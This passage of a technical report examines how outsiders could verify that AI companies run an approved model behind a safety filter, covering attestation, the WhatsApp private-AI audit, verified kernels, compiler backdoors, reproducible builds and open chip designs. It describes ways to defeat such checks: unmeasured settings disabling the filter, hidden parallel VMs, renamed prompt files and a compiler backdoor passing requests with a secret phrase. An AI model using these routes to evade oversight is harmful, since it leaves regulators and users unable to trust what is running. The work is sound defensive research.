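The two main kinds of TEE are enclaves and confidential virtual machines. An enclave, such as one provided by Intel's SGX, protects a single program and leaves out the operating system. That keeps the trusted computing base small, but early enclaves had little memory and developers had to write software specially for them. A confidential virtual machine, which AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX provide, protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software runs almost unchanged.

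The drawback of this convenience is that the virtual machine's kernel is now inside the trusted computing base and has to deal safely with a hypervisor that may be hostile. AI companies mostly accept this. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), observes that having no kernel would be ideal, but running a model on accelerators requires a driver, which needs a kernel.

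The measurement also differs slightly. The processor hashes the virtual machine's initial memory just before the virtual machine starts, and includes this launch digest in the signed report. The report doesn't cover the host's own boot sequence. Intel's TDX adds four registers that software can extend later by the rule above. By convention, they record measurements of the firmware, the bootloader, the kernel and the application.

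### Extending attestation to accelerators

Accelerators sit outside the processor's encrypted memory, so the TEE has to be extended to include them. Nvidia's H100 has its own root of trust, signing key and certificates. According to Meta, the confidential virtual machine requests a signed report from the accelerator as it starts and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. It also checks that the firmware versions are ones Meta deploys. If any check fails, the virtual machine shuts down. Otherwise, its driver sets up an encrypted channel, so a device intercepting traffic between the processor and the accelerator gets only ciphertext.

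A remote verifier doesn't need to repeat these checks, because the launch digest covers the program that performs them. A verifier who has studied that program knows the virtual machine would not have finished starting with a fake accelerator. In WhatsApp's longer chain, the user's phone checks a coordinating virtual machine, which checks the virtual machines that run the models, which check their accelerators. The phone receives direct evidence only about the coordinator, and a bug in any of the checking programs breaks the chain from that point on.

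The protection is also weaker on the accelerator's side. Meta acknowledges that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or the fast NVLink connections between accelerators, although Nvidia's later Blackwell accelerators can encrypt the links. Meta considers the risk lower because the links are fast and there is no commercial equipment for tapping them. That may be reasonable against a dishonest employee, but a state could build its own equipment.

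### What the measurement leaves out

A hash covers only the data fed into it. A program's behavior also depends on its settings, on feature flags that switch parts of it on and off, and on files that it loads later. Suppose a company's server program has a setting that turns off filter F, stored in a file that nobody hashes. The company can change the setting, and its reports will still match the approved measurement. Gloria Z thinks such gaps are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, because an adversary can exploit them without breaking any cryptography.

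Developers can easily create these gaps by accident. Each server needs its own network address and certificates, so including them in the measurement would give every server a different hash. Developers therefore put such details in a separate, unmeasured file, and other settings tend to end up there too.

A launch digest describes the virtual machine only as it started, so an attacker who later takes over its kernel can replace programs without changing the digest. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, reduces this risk by including a hash of its configuration file in the kernel's start-up instructions, which the processor measures. The first program to run then enforces that configuration, checks the accelerators and adds the results to the report. These steps make the start-up record much more complete, but they can't rule out an attacker exploiting a flaw while the machine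 is running.

### The audit of WhatsApp's private AI

WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' phones, so Meta's servers normally can't read them. Meta built the system of confidential virtual machines described above to offer AI summaries without giving up this privacy. A phone connects only if the coordinator's measurement appears in a log signed by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

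Before the launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the design. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of six consultants over four weeks, with full access to the source code. The consultants assumed the attacker might be a Meta engineer with physical access to the servers. They reported 28 issues and rated eight high severity.

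Incomplete measurement caused two of the most serious flaws. Each virtual machine loaded a disk of settings from its host after the processor had taken the measurement. One file on the disk set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load extra code from a file it points to. An insider could put malicious code on the disk, disguised as a routine data file, and point LD_PRELOAD to it. The code would run with full privileges, the attestation would still pass, and the insider could read users' messages. Meta responded by treating the settings file as hostile rather than adding it to the measurement. It now accepts only a fixed list of variables, with short values made of harmless characters.

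The other gap involved ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system and can contain small programs that the kernel runs. The hypervisor supplies these tables, and the measurement didn't cover them. The auditors made up a device whose table wrote a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that contains the expected hash of the tables and checks the tables it receives against it. The launch digest covers the expected hash, so nobody can change it unnoticed.

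Some checks were missing on the verifier's side. WhatsApp's phones accepted the firmware version in AMD's report without comparing it with the certificate, so old, compromised firmware could report a newer version. The reports also contained no nonce, so an old report could be reused. An engineer could have bought an AMD processor, run Meta's genuine software on it, and attacked the memory once to extract the encryption key. He could then have used that key and the saved report indefinitely on an ordinary machine in Meta's network. The virtual machines that ran the models switched on the accelerators' confidential mode but never requested an attestation, so a device impersonating an Nvidia accelerator could have recorded everything it received. Meta fixed all three flaws.

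A flaw that the auditors rated as low severity would matter more for AI governance than it did for WhatsApp. Meta publishes hashes of its models and prompts. It computed each hash from the contents of the files, in alphabetical order of their names, but didn't include the names in the hash. Suppose a folder contains one prompt for summarising long conversations and another for short ones. An insider could rename the files without changing their order, so that the system used the short prompt for long conversations, and the hash would stay the same. Meta did not fix this, replying that such files can't contain code that the virtual machine would run. That answer is fair if the aim is to keep messages secret, but it would be a poor one from a company claiming to serve model M behind filter F, because swapping files could put a different model or filter instruction in use under an approved hash.

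Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before the launch, partly resolved four and left eight minor ones open. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) states that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model. That slightly overstates the fixes, since the full report lists two high-severity issues as only partly resolved. Outsiders still can't rebuild the virtual machines from source. They also can't confirm that the chips Meta uses are sound, although Meta now publishes a log of them. The chips are a practical worry because researchers have already extracted signing keys from some AMD processors and put them online.

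The Trail of Bits audit is good evidence about how attested systems go wrong, but weaker evidence that Meta's is now secure, because the consultants had a fixed amount of time, carried out no physical attacks, and did not review AMD's or Nvidia's firmware. NCC Group (2025) ran a separate audit, mostly by reading the source code, and heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 vulnerabilities in its report, though some may overlap with the 28. Trail of Bits regards its findings as implementation mistakes, not fundamental flaws in TEEs, and expects other companies to repeat them. It says Meta would have found many of them by testing what happens when a component misbehaves. In one case, a program printed an error when a model file failed its check, but the main service started anyway.

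### Questions an attestation cannot answer

An attestation identifies code but doesn't show whether the code is correct or does what the verifier wants. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs a personal AI assistant in an Amazon enclave and confirms that its measurement is right. The attestation is accurate, but the assistant works by sending every prompt to an outside company's model, so the data leaves the enclave anyway.

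The report also can't prove that the chip that signed it is trustworthy. Distrust compares a forged report to looped footage from a security camera. As a partial remedy, it proposes collecting attestations from several technologies and assuming a compromise unless they agree. This makes forgery harder but doesn't protect secrets, because one bad processor can leak whatever data it handles. The scheme is also still mostly a plan, and its prototype supports only Amazon's enclaves.

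Finally, an attestation can't prove that the approved software is the only software running, even on a single server. The hypervisor can start a second virtual machine beside the approved one, with a different model and no filter, and neither can detect the other. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the operator hid 1% of that capacity, it could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in about 100 days.

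## Software that outsiders can check

A remote attestation gives the verifier the hash of a program, which is of little use until somebody has worked out what the program does. Working that out is practical only if the program is small, so engineers have spent decades shrinking the software that security depends on, and they have proved a little of it correct. The verifier also needs evidence that the program was built from the source code people read. This evidence is hard to get because build tools can add code that isn't in the source.

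### Separation kernels

In the 1970s, military projects tried to build kernels that applied one set of secrecy rules to everything on a shared computer, but the kernels became too complicated to verify. In 1981, the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a simpler kernel, called a separation kernel, that divides a computer into compartments that behave like separate machines and can communicate only through channels chosen by the designer. Small programs inside the compartments apply the secrecy rules instead of the kernel, and the designer arranges the channels so that data has to pass through those programs.

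An AI company could put its network software, filter and model in three separate compartments, then connect the network software to the filter and the filter to the model, with no other connections. No request could then reach the model without passing through the filter, however badly written the network software was. To check this, a verifier would have to examine only the kernel, the list of connections and the filter.

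The US National Security Agency published requirements for separation kernels in 2007 and withdrew them in 2011. The agency explained that a product could meet them without giving enough confidence that the larger system around it would protect national security information.

### What seL4's developers have proved

The kernel with the strongest proofs is seL4, which developers can configure as a separation kernel. It is a microkernel, meaning it handles only essential jobs, such as dividing up memory and passing messages, and leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that built it, seL4 consisted of 8,700 lines of C and some assembly code, and the group verified 7,500 of the C lines. The proof runs to 200,000 lines, about 27 for each verified line. The project took about 25 person-years. Roughly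 12 went into verifying the kernel itself, and most of the rest went into tools and research that later projects could reuse.

The researchers first wrote a specification that describes in formal logic what the kernel should do in response to each request from a program. They then proved that the C code does only what the specification allows. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Nobody has to read the proof's 200,000 lines to believe the result, because Isabelle checks them and its developers have kept the checking code small.

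Some versions of seL4 have further proofs. One shows that the compiled program does what the C code describes. Others show that the kernel stops one application from changing another's data, interfering with its access to resources or learning its secrets without permission. These proofs apply only if the compartments are set up correctly, so there is also a verified program that sets them up from a written description.

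The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, since researchers finished the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers found errors in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the version for multiple processor cores. This is the project's own account, but the contrast is persuasive because the same project produced both the verified and unverified code.

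### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* openly lists the assumptions behind these results, and several are awkward for an AI data centre.

The proofs assume that the hardware works as described and that nobody has tampered with it. They also assume that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, the cache-management code, and 1,200 lines of boot code are correct. This code is short enough for experts to review by hand, and the developers have done so.

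A more serious assumption concerns devices that read and write main memory directly, without going through the processor, as accelerators routinely do. The proofs hold only if such devices are absent or behave properly. Most servers have a component called an IOMMU that limits which memory each device can reach. A system that relied on it would need to include the IOMMU, and the software that configures it, in its trusted computing base (TCB). The Australian group is still working on a clean way for seL4 to support this hardware.

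The secrecy proof doesn't cover timing. A program that can slow another down by competing for the same cache can sometimes infer what the other is doing, and the proof doesn't rule this out. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes efforts to close this gap, which depend entirely on new guarantees from the hardware. It also reports that what researchers have proved doesn't quite match what a developer would expect from seL4's reference manual, so a verified application can't yet build directly on the verified kernel.

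Servers also have many processor cores, and the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified. One alternative is to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core. Researchers at the seL4 Summit in 2026 argued that this would be faster, because they found that when cores share one kernel, its locks can make critical operations take about 50% longer.

### Limiting the damage from memory errors with CHERI

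Nobody will soon prove millions of lines of code correct, so it helps if hardware can limit the damage an error can do. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, does this for errors in how programs use memory, which cause a large share of serious vulnerabilities.

A program finds its data through pointers. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number, the address of the data in memory. Suppose filter F sets aside 100 bytes for a request, starting at address 5000, and a bug lets it accept 140 bytes. The last 40 bytes overwrite whatever is stored from address 5100 onwards. If the overwritten data includes the address of the code that F will run next, an attacker can choose the extra bytes so that F runs the attacker's code.

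CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities. A capability holds an address, its limits (here 5000 to 5099) and permissions such as "read" or "write". The processor also keeps a hidden one-bit tag that marks the capability as genuine. A program can narrow a capability's limits but never widen them, and if it overwrites any part of the capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag. When F tries to write to address 5100, the processor stops it. F probably crashes, but the attacker doesn't gain control of it.

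Developers can also use capabilities to build compartments inside a program. For example, a library that decodes images might receive access to only one image, so an attacker who took over the library would gain very little. Microsoft's security team estimated in 2020 that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in the previous year.

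CHERI doesn't help with errors of logic. If F doesn't check attached files, running it on a CHERI processor won't fix that. Additional software is needed to catch a program that uses memory after giving it up, and developers have to recompile their programs and change some of them. The main obstacle to using CHERI for AI is that ordinary Intel and AMD server processors don't have it. The first CHERI products are small chips, which the next section covers along with open chip designs.

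### What an AI service needs

A typical AI server runs Linux, a driver for its accelerators, and an inference engine, which uses the model's weights to answer users' requests. Linux alone has more than 40 million lines of source code. At the seL4 project's rate of about 300 verified lines per person-year, proving Linux correct would take more than 130,000 person-years, and the code would change many times before the proof was finished.

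A server needs only a fraction of those lines, because much of Linux consists of drivers for hardware the server doesn't have. Engineers therefore build minimal system images. Gloria Z describes an image containing a kernel, a program that starts the others, and the application, without a package manager, remote login or Bluetooth drivers. Distrust's prototype goes further by running the sensitive program in a virtual machine with no network connection and handling the network in a second virtual machine, so an attacker on the internet has no direct route to the sensitive program. The program that starts the others has only about 500 lines. But the sensitive program still runs on a Linux kernel, and the prototype leaves out the accelerators that large models require.

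Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, is trying to replace Linux with the seL4 kernel in confidential virtual machines. At the seL4 summit, its researchers planned to show seL4 booting in one on an AMD processor, using a much smaller replacement for the usual firmware and bootloader. They were still adding remote attestation, and their abstract doesn't mention accelerators.

Running a model on seL4 would require an accelerator driver, and verifying one would be difficult. At the same summit, a team from the security firm Galois reported verifying an existing driver for a network card, using a model of the device they had built from its data sheet. Researchers at UNSW Sydney warned that data sheets are often wrong or incomplete, and are instead deriving the device's behaviour from its chip design. Nvidia doesn't publish its accelerator designs, so outsiders can't derive the accelerators'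 behaviour this way.

It is more realistic to keep the large components and arrange the compartments so that fewer claims depend on them. The table describes the design with separate compartments for the network, F and M, where Linux, the driver and the inference engine are in M's compartment.

| Component | For "every answer passes through F" | For "every answer comes from M" |
|---|---|---|
| Separation kernel, list of connections, IOMMU | Inside the TCB | Inside the TCB |
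| Filter F | Inside | Inside, because F could alter an answer |
| Network software | Outside | Outside, if F encrypts its traffic with users |
| Disk storage | Outside | Outside, if a trusted program hashes the weights as they load |
| Linux, accelerator driver, inference engine | Outside, because their only exit is through F | Inside |
| Accelerators | Outside, if they have no other exit | Inside |

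The middle column is encouraging because millions of lines of code drop out of the trusted computing base for the claim about the filter. But the design has two weak points. First, large models run across many accelerators joined by fast links that the kernel doesn't control, and somebody has to show that none of those links leads outside. Second, if F is a large neural network, it needs its own accelerator and driver, which brings both back into the base.

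Moving components out does not help verify that answers come from M. A bug or back door anywhere in the inference engine could change the answers, and no way of dividing the software into compartments would reveal it.

### AI has made large programs a bigger liability

*Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who argues that if AI makes vulnerabilities 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, unnecessary code becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability. His multipliers are illustrative, but evidence from 2026 supports the direction of his claim.

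Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) reports that Linux developers used to fix roughly 500 catalogued vulnerabilities per release and fixed more than 1,500 in version 7.2. AI tools were searching code that people rarely looked at, and many of the flaws they found were minor and in obscure drivers, so the increase doesn't mean that Linux became less safe. Some bug reports described flaws that didn't exist.

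The number of flaws that somebody has turned into a working attack is a better measure of the danger. OpenAI used AI agents to search Linux and wrote attacks for 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take control of the machine. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* puts the cost at about $1.21 million in computing charges, or less than $1,300 per flaw. These are OpenAI's own figures, published to promote a new model. Linux developers had also patched 61 of the flaws by the time OpenAI finished. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, a criminal group could afford it.

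Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had similar results on a wider range of software, finding 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Checking and repairing flaws is now much slower than finding them. By 22 May, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 and confirmed about 91% of those, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects.

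By contrast, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that Mythos found only one low-severity bug in curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose developers had already searched its 178,000 lines thoroughly. The essay rightly treats this as one case among several, since Firefox's experience was the opposite. But the curl result suggests that a small, well-kept program may eventually run out of flaws that current models can find. Linux may also improve. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, as writing that fixes now arrive faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true".

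Frequent patches also make work for verifiers, because each one changes the program's hash. The verifier then has to approve the new version and stop accepting the old one, which now has a publicly known flaw. Linux developers publish a release every nine or ten weeks and smaller updates in between. A verifier would approve most of these changes without reading them, though it might read the changes to a 10,000-line kernel.

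### AI can also write proofs

Even an untrusted AI can safely write proofs, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) observes that people who trust their proof-checking software have been happily letting language models write the proofs.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, tested this on seL4. They trained a small language model on existing seL4 proofs and had it suggest one proof step at a time. Isabelle tried each step, other tools discarded steps that led to a statement with a counterexample, and the search continued from the most promising position. If the search got stuck, a conventional automatic prover tried to finish the proof. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in the benchmark, while an earlier system that also used trained models had proved less than 10%.

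That percentage overstates how much of the task is done, because the system did best on short proofs. The theorems it proved accounted for only 36.2% of the human-written proof lines. He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save experts 71.1% of their effort, but this comes from a simulation in which it completed proofs that humans had already written, and no engineers used it on new work. *LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for Real-World Verification* (2026) reports a lower rate of 51.67% on a different set of seL4 theorems, which was still nearly double the previous best of 27.06%.

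General-purpose models are improving too. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025, failed to prove an seL4 theorem that takes a human expert three steps. In *Formal Proof with LLMs*, Kaliszyk (2026) reports that newer general-purpose models produced 78,277 lines of Isabelle in 19 working days. They were translating a topology textbook that already supplied the mathematics, whereas verifying software requires finding proofs that no textbook contains. Even so, their speed is striking compared with the years people spent on seL4's 200,000 lines of proof.

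In the seL4 experiments, the models were given the theorems and only had to prove them. If an AI also writes the specification, reviewers need to read it as carefully as they used to read the code, though the specification is usually shorter, which helps. AI will probably make verified kernels, drivers and network software much cheaper to produce over the next few years, but there is no sign yet of a verified inference stack.

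### Thompson's compiler attack

Even a program with a perfect proof has to go through a compiler, which translates source code into the binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture how a compiler could insert a back door that appears in no source code. His example targeted the program that checks passwords, but a compiler could do the same to filter F.

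1. The attacker adds a few lines to the compiler's source code. When the compiler recognises that it is compiling F, it inserts an instruction to let through any request that contains a secret phrase. F's own source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the trick.
2. The attacker adds a second trick. When the compiler recognises that it is compiling *a compiler*, it inserts both tricks into the result.
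3. The attacker compiles this altered source code once, which produces an infected compiler binary.
4. The attacker deletes the added lines, so the compiler's source code is clean again.

From then on, anyone who uses the infected binary to compile the compiler's clean source code gets another infected binary. The back door passes from one version to the next, and reading the source code of F and the compiler will never reveal it.

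Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely write themselves. An expert could in principle find the back door by studying the compiler's binary, but a modern compiler is enormous, and the attacker could also infect the expert's tools.

### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a practical test for this attack in the 2000s. It requires a second compiler, T, of unrelated origin. The tester uses T to compile S, the source code of the suspect compiler binary A. This produces a new compiler, B. The tester then compiles S with B to produce C, and compares C with A.

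| Step | If A is honest | If A is infected |
|---|---|---|
| Compile S with T to get B | B does what S describes | The same, because A played no part |
| Compile S with B to get C | C is identical to A | C is clean, so it differs from A |

B and an untampered A contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them, but both come from the same source code, S, so they should give identical output for identical input. A was originally produced by compiling S with an untampered copy of itself. Compiling S with B should therefore reproduce A bit for bit.

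The test relies on T not containing the same back door. T can have ordinary bugs, or even other back doors, as long as they don't affect how it compiles S. An attacker would have to infect both compilers in a coordinated way to defeat the test. A tester can make this harder by repeating the test with several different compilers as T, including some that predate the suspect. The compilation also has to be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, and the computer that runs the test must not interfere. Wheeler demonstrated the method on real compilers, including the widely used GCC.

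A match proves only that A corresponds to S. If somebody has hidden a back door in S, A will contain it and the test will still succeed. A mismatch also needs investigation, since something innocent, such as a date stored in the file, can cause it.

seL4's binary proof avoids the problem in another way. An automatic tool checks that the compiled kernel does what the C code describes, so it doesn't matter whether the compiler was honest. This works for a small kernel compiled with particular settings, and nobody has done it for anything like Linux.

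### Reproducible builds and tiny seeds

Most attackers can break into the computer where a company builds its software, so they don't need Thompson's ingenuity. In 2020 intruders did this to SolarWinds, an American software company, and thousands of customers installed an update with a back door that was not in the company's source code.

A reproducible build makes this sort of substitution detectable. Anyone who compiles the published source code should get exactly the company's binary, so a back door added during the build shows up as a difference between the two binaries. Distrust argues that attestation is of little use without reproducible builds.

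Getting identical results takes a lot of work, because programs often store the build date or the name of the build folder, and some list files in whatever order the disk supplies them. Developers have to remove these differences and use exactly the same version of every tool and library. The volunteers behind Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, have been doing this for over a decade, and by the mid-2020s about 95% of its packages built identically in tests. The rest still amount to well over a thousand packages. In a 2025 study, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from old versions of Nix, another large software collection, and found that between 69% and 91% were identical, with the rate rising over time.

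These are averages, but a verifier cares about the packages on a particular machine. A minimal image might contain a few dozen, and developers can often make all of them reproducible. But AI programs for Nvidia accelerators depend on libraries that Nvidia distributes only as binaries. An outsider can confirm that a server has the usual Nvidia file but can't rebuild it from source.

Reproducible builds also don't detect Thompson's attack, because everybody who uses the same infected compiler gets the same infected result. Bootstrappable builds address this by starting from a binary small enough for a person to check by hand. In 2023 the GNU Guix project, which develops another Linux distribution, reduced this starting binary, called the seed, to 357 bytes. The seed reads pairs of characters and writes the bytes they represent. Developers use it to build a slightly better tool, then a simple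 compiler, then an old version of GCC, and finally a modern one, with readable source code at every stage.

The trusted base includes slightly more than the seed. The Guix build still ran on an existing Linux kernel and used a ready-made copy of a scripting language to organise the work, and either could in theory interfere. Reviewers also have to read the source code of every intermediate tool. Even so, an attacker would need to hide a back door in readable code or in a kernel that could detect what people were building on it, which is much harder than infecting one popular compiler. Distrust's founders started StageX, a reproducible Linux distribution built from such a seed, and use it for their attested systems.

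None of this helps if the published source code is malicious. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in xz, a compression tool included in most Linux distributions. A contributor had put it there after spending years earning the maintainer's trust. Anyone who rebuilt the release from its official source archive would have reproduced the back door.

### Provenance records and transparency logs

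When a company can't make its build fully reproducible, it can offer a provenance record, which Gloria Z describes as a common alternative. This is a signed statement from a build service, such as GitHub's, that it produced a certain binary from a certain version of the source code. A provenance record is much easier to produce, but the verifier has to trust that the build service is honest and hasn't been compromised. That may be enough for a customer, but a foreign government is unlikely to accept one American company's signed statement about another's software.

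A transparency log deals with a different risk, which is that a company might show trustworthy software to auditors but send something else to a few selected users. One example is the public record of builds that Apple's devices check before connecting to its AI servers.

Users need to be able to check that the log's operator hasn't dropped or changed an entry, without downloading the whole log. The operator therefore hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. Changing any entry would change this final hash. To prove that a release is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, from which the user's device can recalculate the final one. A similar calculation shows that today's log is yesterday's with additions at the end.

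A log's operator could still show different versions of it to different people. Independent organisations called witnesses guard against this by signing the final hash only after checking that it extends the one they signed before. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* points out that the operator still chooses what to submit but can't retract it. Web browsers already rely on public logs to expose fraudulent website certificates.

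A log preserves evidence that a company released bad software, but it doesn't prevent the release, and somebody has to look at the evidence. If the log contains only hashes of binaries that nobody can rebuild, people checking it can see that all users receive the same software but can't tell what it does.

### Can a company keep its code secret and still be audited?

AI companies are unlikely to publish their most valuable weights or all the code that makes their models fast. Whether outsiders could still audit them depends on what the audit is meant to establish.

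The case for allowing secrecy is strongest for weights, because a hash is enough to identify them and publishing them would let anyone run the model without a filter. Gloria Z suggests that weights and users' messages are like numbers fed into a calculation, so an auditor can check the calculation without seeing the numbers.

Inference code is harder to leave out because it performs the calculation. Gloria Z is unsure about leaving it out and warns that incomplete access may make it too difficult to reason about whether the software is correct. The auditors of WhatsApp's private AI system had its full source code.

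Compartments offer a partial solution, because a company could keep its inference engine secret in M's compartment and publish the kernel, the list of connections, F and the program that loads the weights. Outsiders could still confirm that every answer passes through F and that the loader accepts only weights with M's hash. A limit on the size of the secret engine would leave no room in it for a second large model. But the engine could still add hidden instructions to each request or slightly adjust the weights, and either can change a model's behaviour considerably.

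Somebody outside the company has to examine the engine if a claim depends on it. A regulator's experts could do this in confidence, as with chip designs. They could then rebuild the binary themselves and publish its hash, but everyone else would have to trust them. Publishing the source code is stronger because more reviewers have a better chance of noticing a deliberate back door.

AI has weakened the old military argument that secrecy makes a system harder to attack. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can find ways to exploit closed-source software by working backwards from the binary. An attacker still has to obtain the binary, which is difficult when it exists only on a company's servers. Auditors could use the same ability to examine the binary that a company actually runs.

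Rival states would need a stricter procedure. Experts from both sides could meet in a sealed room, read the source code, and compile it with tools that each delegation had built from its own seed. If the results matched, the experts could leave with only the hash. This would protect the company's code about as well as any inspection can, although the experts would still remember what they had read.

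## Open chip designs and what stays closed

Audited software still depends on the chip that runs it, and a chip's design is harder to publish than a program's source code. A software company usually owns most of its code and can choose to publish it, whereas a chip designer works with files that belong to several companies and has usually signed contracts that forbid publishing some of them.

### From idea to factory

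Engineers first write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between a chip's storage cells and which logical operations change it on the way. In an example from Flashbots, the line `F = ~((A & B) | (C & D))` describes a circuit whose output F is off when A and B are both on or C and D are both on, and on otherwise. Engineers can read, search and simulate RTL code much as programmers do with source code.

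A synthesis program turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The factory must be able to make these gates, so they come from its process design kit (PDK). Other programs then place the gates and route the wires. The result is the GDS file, a picture of the whole chip that the factory prints onto silicon layer by layer. Before printing, factories require a final check with a commercial tool such as Siemens's Calibre, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry*.

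| File or object | Who usually controls it | What an auditor learns from it alone | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL | The designer, except for licensed blocks | Whether the intended logic has flaws or back doors | The tools or the factory may have changed it |
| Netlist | The designer, with the same exceptions | Which gates the tools chose | The layout, and analog parts such as sensors |
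| PDK | The factory | How the factory builds each kind of gate | Anything in this particular design |
| GDS | The designer, under the factory's contract | The shape of every layer | The factory may have printed something else |
| Finished chip | The buyer | How one specimen behaves in tests | Functions that no test happens to trigger |

Chips stay closed mainly because factories keep their manufacturing processes secret. A PDK reveals how a factory's process works, so factories normally share it only with customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement also covers any GDS file made with the kit, so a designer who wrote every line of the RTL still can't publish the layout. Designers also license difficult components, such as memory controllers and clock circuits, from companies that don't allow publication.

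The design tools are mostly closed too. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens have an estimated 75 to 90 percent of the market. Companies have used OpenROAD, a free alternative, to design commercial chips at sizes down to 12 nanometres, but engineers who wrote code to connect it to a factory's confidential design kit couldn't share that code.

Publishing only the RTL is still worthwhile. On his blog, bunnie studios, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang mentions a flaw in which a chip refuses to reveal an encryption key but lets software replace it one byte at a time. To find a 16-byte key, an attacker gets the chip to encrypt a test message, sets the first byte of the key to zero, and encrypts the message again. He then zeroes the next byte and repeats this until only the last byte has its original value. He finds that byte by trying all 256 possible values against the last result, then uses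 the result before that to find the second-last byte, and works back to the first. This takes at most 4,096 guesses, compared with about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> for trying every key. Somebody reading the RTL could spot this flaw, which a tester with only the finished chip might never think of.

A design tool could add a back door that doesn't appear in the RTL, as in a hardware version of Thompson's compiler attack. If the netlist is public, auditors can use other software to check that the gates do what the RTL describes. They can also check some of the protections against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption.

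Flashbots suggests that a factory could let a committee of verifiers check the step from netlist to layout by giving them its process design kit and the GDS layout file. The verifiers would run the layout programs on the public netlist and check that they produce the same GDS, much like a reproducible build. One honest member would be enough to expose a mismatch. But the factory would choose the members, and it might not want the check done.

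### What the open projects publish

No major project publishes everything, and the parts they hold back differ.

| Project | Published | Closed | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan, a security chip or a block inside a larger one | RTL, firmware, test results | Layout, randomness source, sensors, memories, power circuits | Chromebooks, with Google's data centres to follow |
| Caliptra, a block inside data-centre chips | Specification, RTL, firmware | The surrounding chip and its layout | Microsoft's cloud and at least one server control chip |
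| TROPIC01, Tropic Square's key-storage chip | Many parts of the design | Layout and some other details | Trezor's Safe 7, a device for storing cryptocurrency keys |
| Baochip-1x, a security chip that can also run general programs | RTL of the parts that process data | Layout, internal bus, USB and analog circuits | Samples and a first production run |

OpenTitan is the most mature of the open chip designs. Google and its partners started it in 2018 as an open root of trust, and lowRISC, a British non-profit, maintains it. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale and that Google expected to use it in its data centres later in the year. More than 40,000 nightly tests exercise over 90% of the design. This testing is thorough by industry standards, but it isn't a formal proof like seL4's.

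lowRISC's *OpenTitan* lists the closed parts, which belong to chip makers and factories. The randomness source is probably the most sensitive of them. If it were predictable, an attacker could guess the keys made from it, however good the published logic was. The chips aren't for sale separately either, so an independent laboratory would have to take them out of Google's products.

The OpenTitan licence also lets a manufacturer add circuits to the design without publishing them, according to OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A verifier therefore can't assume that a chip "based on OpenTitan" contains only the public design.

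A version of OpenTitan called Darjeeling goes inside larger chips. Rivos, an American start-up, announced that it would use Darjeeling in its server processors, and had installed keys in the root of trust by October 2025, according to the OpenTitan timeline. Rivos was also developing an AI accelerator when Meta agreed to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Is Said to Acquire Chips Startup Rivos to Push AI Effort* (2025). OpenTitan could therefore reach AI hardware through Rivos, but lowRISC mentions only the server chips.

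Caliptra is more directly applicable to AI accelerators because it is designed to be built into them. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded it in 2022 as a root of trust that any company can use in its processors, accelerators or storage devices. Microsoft (2025) includes it in the security architecture of its Azure cloud, and Axiado has put it in a chip that controls servers. *Microsoft shows off custom silicon keeping Azure on lockdown*, an automated and less reliable news summary from Briefly, describes it as standard in Azure's 2025 machines. Nvidia's role as a founder doesn't establish that its accelerators contain Caliptra.

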